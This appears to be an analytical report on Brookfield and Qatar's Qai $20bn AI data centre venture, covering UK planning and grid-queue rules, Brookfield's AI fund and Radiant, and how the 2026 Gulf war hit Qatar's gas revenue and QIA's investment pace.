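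Anthony at GridteamAI thinks the cost of electricity is the best single explanation for why Britain has built so little data centre capacity. Expensive electricity is certainly a handicap, but chips cost more. Computing hardware for 100 MW costs about £2.3bn at Epoch AI's rates, or £460m a year over five years. An operator with customers waiting might accept an extra £136m a year for electricity to start earning sooner. The electricity price matters more if those customers can just as easily use a data centre in France.

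The other part of the offer concerns planning and extends beyond the zones. Large data centres normally need permission from the local council. In October 2025 the government took a step towards letting developers use the national route for major infrastructure instead, according to UK Parliament's *National Infrastructure Planning* (2025). According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government also promised a national policy statement to guide decisions on such projects and considered making data centres a "critical national priority". It had published a draft statement by November 2026.

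Under the Covenant, a "strategic" data centre must now meet more conditions to get help. It must agree a plan for investment in the local area, report its energy and water use each year, and capture waste heat if someone nearby can use it. New sites should also use no more than 1.3 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers. These terms respond to growing opposition from people who live near proposed sites, which Carbonez (2026) describes in *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance*. Chen (2026) reports in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* that the growth minister has nevertheless said data centres will go ahead as "essential infrastructure".

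### The queue for the grid

Developers can wait up to eight years for a grid connection, according to the trade body techUK in Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). The energy regulator Ofgem reports in *Curate* (2026) that contracts for future electricity demand rose from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025. About 315 data centre projects account for some 73 GW of this, compared with Great Britain's total peak demand of 45 GW in 2025.

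Most of those data centres will never be built. Ofgem blames the low cost of joining and staying in the queue, which encourages developers to reserve capacity without a customer, finance or planning permission. These reservations then delay projects that are ready to build.

In July 2026 Ofgem proposed a refundable fee for data centres above 40 MW, set at 2.5% to 7.5% of the average cost of building one. Developers would guarantee the money when they accept a grid connection offer and lose it if they drop out. For a 100 MW data centre, the fee would be £24m to £71m. These figures imply a building cost of £9.5m per megawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate without computing hardware, so Ofgem's average evidently excludes the chips.

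Developers would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer, had ordered the main electrical equipment and could finance the work. Those who failed could lose their place. Radiant needs a tenant for Drax anyway, but these rules, if they covered the project, would set a deadline for finding one. Ofgem planned to decide on the rules later in 2026. Separately, the UK government has proposed reserving future capacity for projects it considers strategic, including data centres, in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*.

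The queue for grid connections makes old power stations attractive. Drax uses only 2.6 GW of its 4 GW of grid access for generation, and it already has cooling systems. The first phase still needs approvals from regulators and network companies.

### Rival offers

US technology companies made the largest pledges, a combined £31bn around President Trump's state visit in September 2025. Microsoft's $30bn made up about three-quarters of that. The table lists the main foreign pledges alongside the Drax plan. It includes Bahrain's £2bn partnership with Britain, which another minister mentioned in an answer published on Parallel Parliament.

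| Investor | Sum | Site | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $30bn over four years, about half for buildings and equipment | Several, including Loughton, Essex | Announced September 2025 |
| Google | £5bn over two years, including research | Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire | Data centre opened September 2025 |
| Blackstone, a US asset manager | £10bn | Cambois, Northumberland | Council approved plans in March 2025 |
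| Brookfield and Radiant, with capital from the venture | £2.5bn at first, possibly over £20bn | Drax, North Yorkshire | Agreement signed November 2026; no final investment decision |
| Qatar, under the 2022 partnership | Up to £10bn, all sectors | None named | No delivery figure published |
| Bahrain | £2bn, including technology, energy and manufacturing | None named | Partnership agreed by October 2025 |

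Microsoft and Google are their own main customers, so they can build without first finding a tenant. Blackstone's project is closer to Drax, with an asset manager putting clients' money into a very large site in the north of England, next to a former coal power station.

Government diplomacy probably contributed less to these investments than ministers claim. Executives from Blackstone and the warehouse owner Prologis told a House of Commons committee that Britain's recent trade and technology deals with the US had improved investor sentiment but had not caused their investments. Prologis had already been investing in Britain for 30 years.

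The Gulf pledges were different because governments negotiated them and announced a national total before anyone had picked a project. Drax has a site and a first-phase budget, so it is much easier to check than the £10bn pledged in 2022. If the venture commits money before the partnership ends in 2027, ministers may well also count Qatar's share towards the 2022 pledge.

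## Qai and the $20 billion venture are announced, December 2025

Qatar's government launched Qai on 8 December 2025, and Qai announced the $20bn venture with Brookfield the next day. Qai had no public record of building or buying anything. Brookfield planned to invest through BAIIF, which was less than three weeks old and had raised half of its target.

### A new state company

Qai belongs to QIA. Qatar's Government Communications Office said in *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions* that Qai will develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. It will also give customers access to powerful computers and tools for deploying AI systems. The government did not name a chief executive. Kamel (2025) noted in *Qatar establishes AI company as Gulf positions itself as tech hub* that it also did not specify how much money QIA was putting in.

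Qai's chairman is Abdulla Al Misnad, who heads the executive office of Qatar's prime minister and sits on QIA's advisory board, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches national AI company under QIA*. A senior official close to the head of government therefore oversees Qai, much as the UAE's national security adviser oversees MGX. That probably helps Qai get land, power and permits in Qatar, but it makes Qai harder to present abroad as an ordinary commercial investor.

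In Qatar News Agency's *Qai Chairman to QNA* (2025), Qai's chairman, Al Misnad, spoke of turning technology developed in Qatar into products ready for wide use. KrASIA's *Qatar launches AI investment firm Qai* (2025) reports that Qai will assess and commercialise frontier technology but will not create large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Qatar already had a national language model, Fanar. Qai later formed a research partnership with Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha.

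Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia had national AI companies that were older than Qai and had accomplished far more. The table draws mainly on a list of Gulf deals that EnterpriseAM published with its report on the venture.

| Company | State fund behind it | Main projects at home by early December 2025 | In the US chip approval of November 2025? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | Mubadala | Stargate UAE, on a planned 5 GW campus, with OpenAI, Nvidia and others | Yes |
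| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund | Up to $10bn with AMD (partly in the US), over $5bn with Amazon Web Services, $3bn with the data centre company AirTrunk, 500 MW with xAI, 500 MW with Nvidia | Yes |
| Qai, Qatar | QIA | Compute centre with Brookfield, no capacity given | No |

Qai's $20bn venture, announced on the company's second day, was larger than Humain's three deals with a stated value combined, which total about $18bn. However, Humain's partners include two chip designers, a cloud company and an AI developer that needs computing capacity itself. Brookfield could offer Qai capital and experience of building and running infrastructure, but Qai still had to find chips and customers.

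### The announcement of 9 December

Brookfield and Qai announced a partnership "to establish" a joint venture, which suggests they had not yet set it up. Saini, Maccioni and Gonzalez reported for Reuters that the two companies had already formed it. The difference matters because partners can agree to create a venture without putting any money into it.

The partners were most definite about their plans for Qatar. They said they "will contribute capital and operating expertise" to AI infrastructure there, including "fully integrated AI facilities". They named one project, an Integrated Compute Center, which would offer high-performance computing to customers across the region. Qatar's government would provide "strategic support" by investing in skills and supply chains. The partners did not mention cheap electricity, free land or a government contract to buy computing capacity, any of which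 would help a data centre's finances more than trained staff would.

Outside Qatar, Brookfield and Qai said only that they would "explore opportunities to co-develop and construct AI infrastructure in select international markets". They did not name a country or set aside part of the $20bn for foreign projects. Nothing in the December 2025 announcement indicated that the venture would emerge eleven months later as the source of capital for a site in Yorkshire.

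They also left out most of what an investor would want to know.

| What the partners did not give | What it would have shown |
| --- | --- |
| Each partner's share | How much Qatar would pay |
| The split of equity and debt | How much of the $20bn the partners had to find themselves |
| Governance | Who picks the projects, and whether one partner can block the other |
| Timetable | How much money the venture needs in any one year |
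| Sites | Whether it has land and a power supply |
| Chips | Which supplier, and whether the US would license the exports |
| Customers | Who would pay for the capacity |

Such gaps are common in a first announcement, when partners may still be negotiating, but they make the $20bn hard to interpret. At Epoch AI's figure of $44bn per gigawatt, it would pay for about 450 MW of data centres, including chips. If customers supplied their own chips, it would pay for about 1.4 GW. The phrases "fully integrated" and "compute center" suggest the smaller capacity.

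The $20bn almost certainly includes borrowing. If it were all equity, split evenly, Brookfield's side would have to contribute $10bn, which is BAIIF's entire target. With 70% debt, as in the earlier example, the equity would be $6bn, or $3bn each. QIA could afford that, since it invested $16.6bn in 2025. BAIIF could too, but $3bn in one country would be a large part of a $10bn fund, so Brookfield would probably bring in co-investors.

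Brookfield's later calls with investors added little. In February 2026 Connor Teskey, who had just succeeded Bruce Flatt as chief executive of the asset manager, listed the venture among transactions already announced for the AI programme. He described it as "focusing on developing integrated AI infrastructure in Qatar" and did not repeat the line about other countries, according to Brookfield's *Q4 2025 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026). In May Teskey used a US power deal to show how fast the AI business was growing, according to Brookfield's *Q1 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026). In August Sikander Rashid, who runs AI infrastructure at Brookfield, named government-backed projects in Canada, the European Union and South Korea, and referred to "other parts of the world" without naming Qatar.

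### How $10bn is supposed to become $100bn

Brookfield launched BAIIF on 19 November 2025 with a target of $10bn in equity commitments. Investors including Nvidia, KIA and Brookfield itself had already committed $5bn, according to Brookfield (2025), which did not disclose how much each had promised. Because KIA is an investor, some Kuwaiti state money would go into the Qatari venture if BAIIF invested in it. Nvidia would get some of its money back as sales, because BAIIF plans to build mainly on Nvidia's designs.

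The fund can invest in AI data centres (which Brookfield calls "AI factories"), on-site power plants, compute, and other businesses in the supply chain. Rashid told investors in August 2026 that more than half of the fund's scope would lie outside data centres, in areas with less competition and better returns (Brookfield, *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript*, 2026). BAIIF prioritises projects with creditworthy customers and contracted income.

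BAIIF and co-investors would provide the equity for a large project, which would borrow the rest of the money it needed. Brookfield says the fund, co-investors and lenders could together pay for up to $100bn of infrastructure.

Brookfield has not published the proportions. In February 2026 Teskey expected the programme to be "well north of $20 billion" with co-investment, which appears to mean equity. The table shows the results of several possible combinations.

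| Co-investment and debt | BAIIF | Co-investors | Lenders | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No co-investment, 70% debt | $10bn | $0 | $23bn | $33bn |
| Co-investors match the fund, 70% debt | $10bn | $10bn | $47bn | $67bn |
| Co-investors put in twice as much, 70% debt | $10bn | $20bn | $70bn | $100bn |
| Co-investors match the fund, 80% debt | $10bn | $10bn | $80bn | $100bn |

MGX's AI Infrastructure Partnership also plans on about 70% debt. To reach $100bn with that much borrowing, Brookfield has to raise two dollars from co-investors for every dollar in the fund. Borrowing more instead would be difficult for projects that own chips, because lenders will want their money back before the chips are out of date.

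Raising the first $10bn has taken longer than Brookfield expected. It had planned to hold the first close, when the fund formally admits its first investors, before the end of 2025, according to PE Insights' *Brookfield smashes fundraising record, lifts credit reach with Oaktree acquisition*. It later moved the date to the first half of 2026 and held the close at the end of June.

The fund had hardly grown by then. Commercial Observer's *Brookfield Asset Management Raises Record $77B in Q2* (2026) lists $5bn of commitments to the AI fund among the quarter's successes, but most of this must be the $5bn that Brookfield announced in November. Brookfield's infrastructure and energy businesses raised $12.5bn in the quarter, of which three other funds accounted for $11.1bn, leaving at most $1.4bn of new money for the AI fund.

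Rashid said in August that demand for the fund remained strong and that talks with several industrial companies were well advanced. In November 2026 Brookfield reported that AI infrastructure and infrastructure debt had together attracted $10bn over the past year, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary of the filing, *Brookfield Asset Management Q3 FRE $864M (+15%), DE $763M (+15%)* (2026). That total includes the original $5bn, and the summary doesn't show how much of the rest went to BAIIF.

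### Where the $20bn fits

Brookfield assigned the $100bn much faster than it raised the equity. By the time it announced the venture with Qai, it had presented a $5bn agreement with Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power equipment, and up to $30bn of investment in France and Sweden as part of the programme. The $20bn for Qai brought the total to up to $55bn, eleven times the fund's commitments.

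How much of the $20bn counts towards Brookfield's $100bn programme depends on how Brookfield defines the programme, and it has given two definitions. In November, the $100bn was the value of the assets that BAIIF, its co-investors and their lenders would acquire. In December, it was the "total investment" that Brookfield aimed to "mobilize". The December definition is broad enough to include Qai's own money, so the full $20bn would count and make up a fifth of the programme. Under the November definition, Qai's contribution would count only if Brookfield treats Qai as a co-investor.

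On either reading, the programme's $100bn already includes at least part of the venture's $20bn, so adding the two to get $120bn would count some of the money twice. Some coverage also confused the fund with the programme. BAIIF's own target is $10bn, but Saini and colleagues wrote that it aimed to invest up to $100bn, and Middle East AI News gave that figure as the fund's target.

The $100bn total has since become much less meaningful. By August 2026 Brookfield had raised the Bloom agreement to $25bn and the French plan from €20bn to €30bn. Together with the Qai venture and the Kentucky campus, these headline sums come to about $180bn, excluding Sweden. Teskey said Brookfield's property, credit, energy and general infrastructure funds would pay for some of the AI deals. This makes it easier for Brookfield to finance a project in Qatar or Britain if BAIIF falls short, but it also makes it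 impossible to tell from the published totals how much money is available for either.

### Radiant

Brookfield launched Radiant alongside BAIIF to build data centres and sell computing capacity from them. In February 2026 Radiant merged with Ori Industries, a London company founded in 2019. Ori rented out AI chips and sold software for customers to run their own AI clouds, according to Tech.eu's *Radiant and Ori merge to deliver sovereign AI cloud at utility scale* (2026) and PwC (2026), which advised Ori. Ori's founder, Mahdi Yahya, became Radiant's president, and Vishal Padiyar is executive chair.

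The merger valued Radiant at $1.3bn, according to three people and a document cited in Reuters' *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion after merger* (2026). At the end of 2024, Ori had £42.5m of assets after short-term liabilities, less than 5% of that valuation, and its debt had risen from £4.4m to £11.3m in a year. Reuters could not establish how much of the $1.3bn was for Ori. Most of the valuation probably reflects Brookfield's new money and what investors expect Radiant to build. Ori's shareholders, including the venture arm of Saudi Aramco, exchanged their stakes for shares in Radiant, so another Gulf state company presumably owns a small part of Drax's British partner.

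Radiant is mainly targeting governments, telecoms operators and large companies. It plans to keep their data inside national borders and sign contracts that cover a chip's estimated life of about five years, according to Private Equity Wire's *Brookfield acquires Ori to launch AI chip leasing venture*, which cites Bloomberg. Ori's on-demand service continues for customers who want chips quickly and for a short time.

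A company that rents chips by the hour has to cut its prices when better chips arrive, perhaps before it has earned back what it paid. A customer who signs for the full five years takes on that risk instead. Radiant therefore needs customers who are confident they'll still want today's chips in year five, or who care more about where their data is stored than about having the latest hardware. Governments fit the second description better than most AI companies do.

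Radiant is the second seed investment by Brookfield's BAIIF, after Bloom, and the first that owns compute. The companies said BAIIF gave Radiant "a direct pipeline to a $100 billion investment program", but BeBeez (2026) points out that the money also has to cover other data centres and energy projects. Radiant could not pay for a large site alone. The £2.5bn first phase at Drax would cost more than two and a half times what the company was worth in February.

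The partners did not name an operator for the compute centre in Qatar in their announcement of 9 December, and they did not mention Radiant. Radiant would be an obvious choice, since Brookfield created it partly to support its work with governments.

### Why the partners wanted it, and the doubts

QIA's chief executive, Mohammed Al-Sowaidi, linked the venture to Qatar's plan to diversify its economy and to QIA's long relationship with Brookfield. QIA and Brookfield already owned Canary Wharf together, and QIA's chairman had met Flatt in the US shortly before the announcement. Al Misnad expected the venture to attract investment and skilled people to Qatar.

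Brookfield was attracted by larger projects with safe customers. Teskey said in February that data centre investors used to pay for the building and racks, but can now also pay for the chips, servers and power supply under a long contract with a hyperscaler or a government. He regarded governments as "very high-quality credit", meaning they are very likely to pay.

The venture would fit that description well if Qatar's government became its main customer. Qatar would then both help pay for the data centre and rent its capacity. Brookfield's clients would have a reliable tenant, and Qatar would carry most of the loss if Qatari companies and ministries needed less computing than expected. Neither partner has announced such a contract, so this is only one way the venture could work.

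Middle East AI News argued that Brookfield could help Qatar make up for its slow start by offering access to international capital and experience of large construction projects. That is reasonable, but Brookfield could help less with Qatar's other disadvantages. It cannot grant a US export licence, and G42 and Humain had already spent months signing up the best-known chip designers and AI companies. Nvidia's stake in BAIIF might help Qatar buy chips once it had a licence.

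The supply of skilled workers was another weak point for the region. Kamel reported that on the day of Qai's launch, the IMF's Middle East director, Jihad Azour, said Gulf countries needed to reform their labour markets and attract innovators if they wanted to be more than a place to invest. Qatar's promise to invest in skills addresses this directly, but the government did not say how much it would spend. The World Bank also advised Gulf governments to charge prices for energy and water that reflect their scarcity. Doing so would raise costs for any data centre in Qatar.

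The wider doubt was whether the world was building too much AI infrastructure. Zawya noted "growing warnings of an AI bubble" when Brookfield launched BAIIF. Supporters of the venture could point to McKinsey's estimate that AI would require $5.2tn of investment in data centres by 2030, and to Brookfield's own estimate of $7tn over ten years for the whole supply chain. Brookfield's estimate is lower per year, although the company earns fees on whatever its clients invest. By August 2026 it had raised the estimate to $10tn. Global forecasts are weak evidence of demand in Qatar, since customers could rent the same computing power in Riyadh, Abu Dhabi or Texas.

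When Brookfield reported its results in August 2026, Rashid called questions about overbuilding "reasonable" and said that some capital would inevitably be wasted, as in the railway boom of the 1800s and the fibre-optic boom of the early 2000s. A JPMorgan analyst asked whether the market was getting crowded, and Rashid agreed that several rival AI funds had appeared since BAIIF's launch.

Brookfield's defence is that it does not build without a customer. Its contracts are "take-or-pay", so the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Brookfield aims to recover its money and earn its return within the contract. These terms protect investors from a fall in demand as long as the customer stays solvent. If the venture with Qai followed the same policy, most of the $20bn would stay unspent until a customer signed a long contract.

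## War in the Gulf and the venture's first year, January to October 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, less than three months after Brookfield and Qai announced their venture. Iran attacked several Gulf states, including Qatar, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Qatar's gas income, which supports both the state budget and QIA, fell sharply. By the end of October the venture still had no publicly named site.

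### Missiles and tankers

Qatar exports most of its gas as liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Ras Laffan, the world's largest LNG plant. Iranian missiles hit the plant on 18 and 19 March and damaged two of Qatar's 14 LNG production units. Saad al-Kaabi, chief executive of the state company QatarEnergy, told Reuters that the damage had cut Qatar's LNG export capacity by 17%, would cost an estimated $20bn a year in revenue and would take three to five years to repair (El Dahan, Mills and Saba). S&P Global reports the same figures from a company statement.

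Later accounts often give the $20bn without saying that it is an annual loss, or give only the three-year repair time. By QatarEnergy's figures, the loss over the whole repair period would be $60bn to $100bn. The annual estimate looks high for 12.8 million tonnes of LNG, at about $1,560 a tonne. It probably includes other products, such as condensate (a light oil whose exports al-Kaabi expected to fall by about 24%), and may assume wartime prices.

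Qatar lost more exports to the blockade than to the missiles. Its tankers have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, whereas Abu Dhabi can pipe some of its oil to Fujairah, outside the strait, and Saudi Arabia has ports on the Red Sea. In July, Qatar's tankers stopped for more than three weeks after an attack on one of them, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Sends First LNG Shipment Through Hormuz in Three Weeks* (2026). Ship-tracking data showed no Qatari LNG leaving in August, according to MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026), although some ships may have switched off their transponders. Traffic picked up in September. By early November, loadings at Ras Laffan were back to roughly half the pre-war rate, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026), but ships in the strait were still coming under attack.

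European gas prices were then more than double their pre-war level. Qatar does not get the full benefit of that rise, which could otherwise offset a halving of its exports, because it sells much of its LNG under long-term contracts. It also seems to have exported very little over the summer.

Iran's targets in the Gulf also included technology services infrastructure, according to Kotkin, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The venture had no known data centre, but the war raised the risk for anyone planning one, because a 100 MW site filled with chips would put about $4.4bn in one place, by Epoch AI's cost estimates. Insurers and lenders will probably charge more for such a site in Qatar than they would have in December 2025.

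### What the war did to Qatar's budget

Qatar had planned to spend $61bn in 2026. After LNG revenue collapsed, the government told ministries to cut their budgets by up to 30% and reduced overseas aid, according to LNG Journal. Alhurra reports that a foreign ministry spokesman replied that the 30% cut was a precaution taken at the start of the crisis and applied only to operating expenses, not to salaries or capital projects.

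The cuts did not eliminate the deficit. An economist at the investment bank Jefferies expected it to be about 9% of GDP in 2026, according to a June Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). If Qatar's economy is worth about $200bn, that is about $18bn, slightly more than QIA's total investment in 2025. The credit rating agency S&P said the government was covering its deficit by borrowing and selling assets, and it counted QIA's holdings among the assets available. In May Qatar's finance minister, Ali al-Kuwari, said at a Milken Institute (2026) event that the country was in "crisis mode" and that QIA was "there to assist if needed".

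Qatar could cover an $18bn deficit for more than four years from QIA's listed shares alone, which were worth about $85bn in June. The country had a further $72bn of foreign exchange reserves. Qai's share of the venture would be about $3bn if debt funded 70% of it and the partners split the rest evenly. That is small by comparison and would be spread over several years.

The war did more damage to QIA's plans for growth. Qatar had been expanding its LNG production and expected to earn about $30bn more a year from it. Al-Sowaidi, QIA's chief executive, intended to use some of that money for larger deals, including those needed to meet the $500bn pledge to the US. People familiar with the fund told Bloomberg that the war had made a large surplus less likely. QIA announced the venture when it still expected the extra income to make such deals easy, but that income has not arrived.

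### Gulf funds kept buying

In the war's first two weeks, Gulf governments seemed ready to bring money home. Mills, Uppal and Maccioni report that a Gulf official told Reuters that three of the region's four largest economies had begun to review their funds' strategies and might reverse pledges or sell assets. The Express Tribune's *Financial strain from ME war force Gulf countries to rethink investments* summarises a similar Financial Times report from a few days earlier.

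The official who spoke to Reuters did not name the three countries. The UAE said its investment plans had not changed, and a Saudi source did not expect PIF to revise its long-term plans. But at least one of those two countries must have been among the three, because the only other candidates were Qatar and Kuwait. Qatar's finance ministry did not comment.

The funds' spending followed a different pattern. All the figures in the table come from Global SWF, and they cannot be added together because the periods overlap.

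| Period in 2026 | Funds | Invested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | PIF, Mubadala and QIA | Almost $25bn |
| March to May | The five biggest spenders in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar | Almost $26bn |
| January to June | All Gulf funds | $53.9bn in 108 deals |
| Full year, forecast in October | All Gulf funds | $136bn |

The five funds invested faster in the first three months of the war than they did on average over the previous five years, according to *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf’s ...* (Hancock, 2026). *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports a full-year forecast that would make 2026 the Gulf funds' second-busiest year ever.

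These totals are less impressive than they look, partly because large deals take months to negotiate. Diego Lopez of Global SWF told Bloomberg that many of those completed since February were probably under way before the war. A few very large purchases also make up much of the totals. To reach $136bn for the year, the funds would have to invest about $82bn in the second half, about 50% more than in the first. Three Gulf funds, including QIA, were considering putting about $24bn into Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, a deal unrelated to AI that could account for 18% of the year's total.

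QIA was the exception among the five. According to Hancock, it invested about $2bn less per quarter after the war began, a fall of close to half if measured from its 2025 average of about $4.2bn a quarter. Bloomberg, also citing Global SWF, reported a smaller drop, with QIA spending about $1.2bn a month from January to May, 14% below its monthly average for 2025. Both can be true if QIA spent heavily in January and February and then slowed down.

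The slowdown may have been temporary. In October Al-Sowaidi said the conflict had not altered the fund's pace (Varghese, 2026, *QIA maintains investment pace, looks at long-term opportunities, says CEO*). *Qatar’s wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue* (Warner and Martin, 2026) also described QIA as still buying that month. A chief executive has good reason to offer such reassurance during a war, because a fund that looks short of cash gets worse prices when it sells. But even the lower rate was more than three times QIA's monthly average for 2024.

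### QIA's AI deals of 2026

QIA's best-known wartime investment was in Anthropic, whose shares it had first bought in September 2025. Anthropic raised $65bn at a valuation of $965bn at the end of May, according to Fortune (2026). Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA took part. Anthropic said it would use the money to expand its computing capacity, so some of QIA's investment will go towards renting data centres rather than buying them.

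QIA also joined a $1bn funding round for SambaNova, an American AI chip designer, according to Zawya's *Qatar Investment Authority participates in SambaNova's $1bln Series E funding round*. As with its earlier deals, the figure is the total from all investors. In June Bloomberg expected QIA to make a significant commitment to the stock market listing of SpaceX, which had by then merged with the AI developer xAI.

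During the war, QIA also committed $500m to the American private equity firm General Atlantic, bought stakes in the fitness-tracker company Whoop and the satellite company Iceye, and took part in the $10.7bn purchase of AES, a US electricity company. None of these investments required QIA to start a large construction project.

Al-Sowaidi already wanted to be selective about AI before the war put pressure on the budget. "The thing to worry about in AI innovation is short-term heat," he told Bloomberg, in an interview summarised by MENA Startup Digest's *Qatar’s $580B Sovereign Fund Adopts Selective Strategy For AI Investments*. QIA would prefer companies that had been operating for some time, and would look at measures such as their revenue. Anthropic met that test by May 2026, but a new data centre venture can meet it only if a customer signs a contract that guarantees the revenue in advance.

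### More money for projects at home

In September, Qatar's prime minister launched Doha Investment, QIA's domestic division, and presented a five-year pipeline of $60bn of projects and opportunities in Qatar, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar unveils 5-year pipeline of $60bn projects, opportunities* (2026). The pipeline averages $12bn a year, nearly three-quarters of what QIA invested worldwide in 2025.

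QIA would not have to pay for all of it. The platform is meant to expand the private sector's role in the economy, according to Qatar Living's *Qatar Launches Doha Investment to Grow QIA’s Domestic Portfolio* (2026), and a pipeline was presented to investors in New York, presumably to attract foreign money as well. Still, the pipeline gives the government a long list of domestic projects to compare with a data centre abroad. The Integrated Compute Center that the venture plans in Qatar would fit that list much better than a site in Yorkshire.

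### How much of the AI build-out Gulf funds pay for

Nobody publishes a figure for the Gulf funds' share of AI data centre spending, but the available numbers set limits on it. The table compares three measures of state funds' investment with the roughly $750bn that the biggest technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

| What is counted | Amount | Compared with $750bn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything Gulf funds are forecast to invest in 2026 | $136bn | 18% |
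| A quarter of that, as a guess at the part for AI companies and data centres | $34bn | 4.5% |
| Disclosed direct investment in data centres, chips and power by all the world's sovereign wealth funds in 2025 | $8.5bn | 1.1% |

The first row is an upper limit the funds cannot approach, because they also buy film studios, banks and pipelines. The last row is probably too low, mainly because it leaves out shares in AI developers. A reasonable estimate is 1% to 5%, probably in the lower half of that range. The true share may be smaller still, because the $750bn excludes spending by asset managers such as Brookfield and by smaller data centre operators. Borrowing raises the share, since each dollar of a fund's equity can support two or three dollars of debt.

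Patterson, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, warns in *Disappearing Gulf Capital* that a retreat by Gulf funds could hurt American technology companies. He argues that they would have to borrow more, and that no other pool of state money is as large and willing. A loss of 1% to 5% of the money would hardly affect Microsoft or Google. It would be more serious for AI developers, which depend on selling shares to outside investors, and for data centre projects that have a Gulf fund as a founder and no tenant.

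### Home for repairs or abroad for safety

Commentators made opposite predictions about the war's effect on the funds. Some predicted that Gulf governments would need the money at home. Patterson expected them to redirect capital towards repairs, defence and lost revenue, at least for a while. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated in April that repairs to the region's energy infrastructure alone would cost more than $25bn. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* cites a UN estimate that total losses could approach $200bn.

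The six Gulf states' funds hold about $6tn. Losses of $200bn would be a little over 3% of that, so most governments could cover them without abandoning their investments abroad. Patterson's main example of a shift towards investing at home is Saudi Arabia's PIF, which is reducing the foreign share of its investments from 30% to 20%. But PIF had been working on a new strategy since 2025, and Patterson accepts that the change is not mainly a response to the war.

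The other prediction was that a war at home would make foreign assets more attractive. UAO Research (2026), a newsletter for institutional investors, argued that a state whose income depends on one threatened source should own as much of everything else as possible. Jahangir Aka, a London consultant, made the argument more cautiously. He told Reuters that foreign holdings were still producing income while Gulf exports were blocked, so governments had little reason to sell them, though they might delay new commitments.

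The Gulf funds' record totals seem to support the second prediction. Almost half of the money in the first half of 2026 went to the US, and 17% to China, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). But safety does not explain all of it. Between March and May, PIF put $6.1bn into emerging markets and $2.43bn into developed ones, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority also favoured emerging markets by about two to one. Funds mainly looking for safety would probably have favoured developed markets.

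Regional totals are a poor guide to Qatar. Abu Dhabi accounted for about half of the Gulf funds' deals in that period, and it could still export some oil. Qatar had the most trouble exporting and was the only one of the three countries whose fund slowed. Rachel Ziemba, who runs a consultancy on Gulf economies, expected QIA to invest more at home, including in infrastructure, while keeping some focus on deals abroad because they bring in new income.

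The outcome will probably depend on how long the war lasts. An economist told EnterpriseAM in June that four or five months of lost revenue would not be enough to change QIA's long-term plans, but assumed that shipping would fully resume by the third quarter, which did not happen. DW quoted an analyst in March who also expected little effect on investment abroad but warned that a longer conflict could change this.

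On the evidence to October, the war has slowed QIA's growth but has not forced it to retreat. It can still pay for a few billion dollars of data centres, but choosing where to build them is harder. A data centre in Britain would earn money that doesn't depend on Hormuz, which is the best financial argument for the venture to invest abroad. Building in Qatar would create work when the economy needs it, but the data centre would be next to the gas industry that Iran attacked.

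### The venture's own projects

By the end of October 2026, Brookfield and Qai had announced one specific project, the Integrated Compute Center in Qatar, but had not given its location, capacity, operator or opening date. Bloomberg reported in June that senior Brookfield executives had signalled that the venture was on track. That rules out a quiet cancellation by then, but it doesn't show that work had started.

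*Brookfield卡達設辦公室 海灣基礎建設投資掀新局* (簡, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, describes a similar situation in late October. It lists the choice of specific projects, capital spending, the financing structure and the timetable as things still to watch for. The partners did not attach the venture's name to a second site, Drax, until November.

The compute centre also needs a US export licence for advanced chips, and neither Brookfield nor Qai has announced one. In Qatar, $20bn would buy about 450 MW of capacity, which would need some 225,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is more than six times the 35,000 that the US allowed each of G42 and Humain. Unless the US allows far more chips for Qatar, the venture would have to build there slowly or spend part of the money elsewhere.

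Export controls may therefore have encouraged the partners to look abroad, even though their original announcement put Qatar first. Britain has easier access to American chips and is out of range of the fighting. However, neither partner has cited these advantages, and the need for customers could also explain the move.

### Qai on its own

Qai has made more visible progress without Brookfield. In October 2026 it announced that it was installing AI chips in an existing data centre in Qatar owned by the local operator MEEZA, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). Qai provides the chips and sells computing services to companies, while MEEZA provides the building, power and day-to-day maintenance. Customers' data will stay in Qatar under Qatari law.

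Renting space lets Qai start serving customers without waiting for a new building. It also avoids the largest risk described earlier, owing money on an empty data centre. But renting limits what Qai can install. Its chief operating officer, Saad Sabah al-Kuwari, said it was using the most advanced chips "compatible with the data centre infrastructure", which suggests that the building could not support the newest and most power-hungry systems.

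The companies called this an "initial deployment" and gave no price, capacity or number of chips. They did not name the manufacturer or mention an export licence. The project is probably small, since it fits into a building that MEEZA already runs for other customers. Nothing in the announcement connects it to Brookfield or the $20bn.

### Brookfield on its own

Brookfield announced in October that it would open an office in Doha. La República's *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, linked the office to the partnership with Qai. But the office will mainly handle credit, including the business of Oaktree, a lender and debt investor that Brookfield owns. Brookfield already manages about $20bn of assets in the Gulf, according to 簡. These assets are in property, credit, private equity and infrastructure, and are separate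 from the venture's $20bn.

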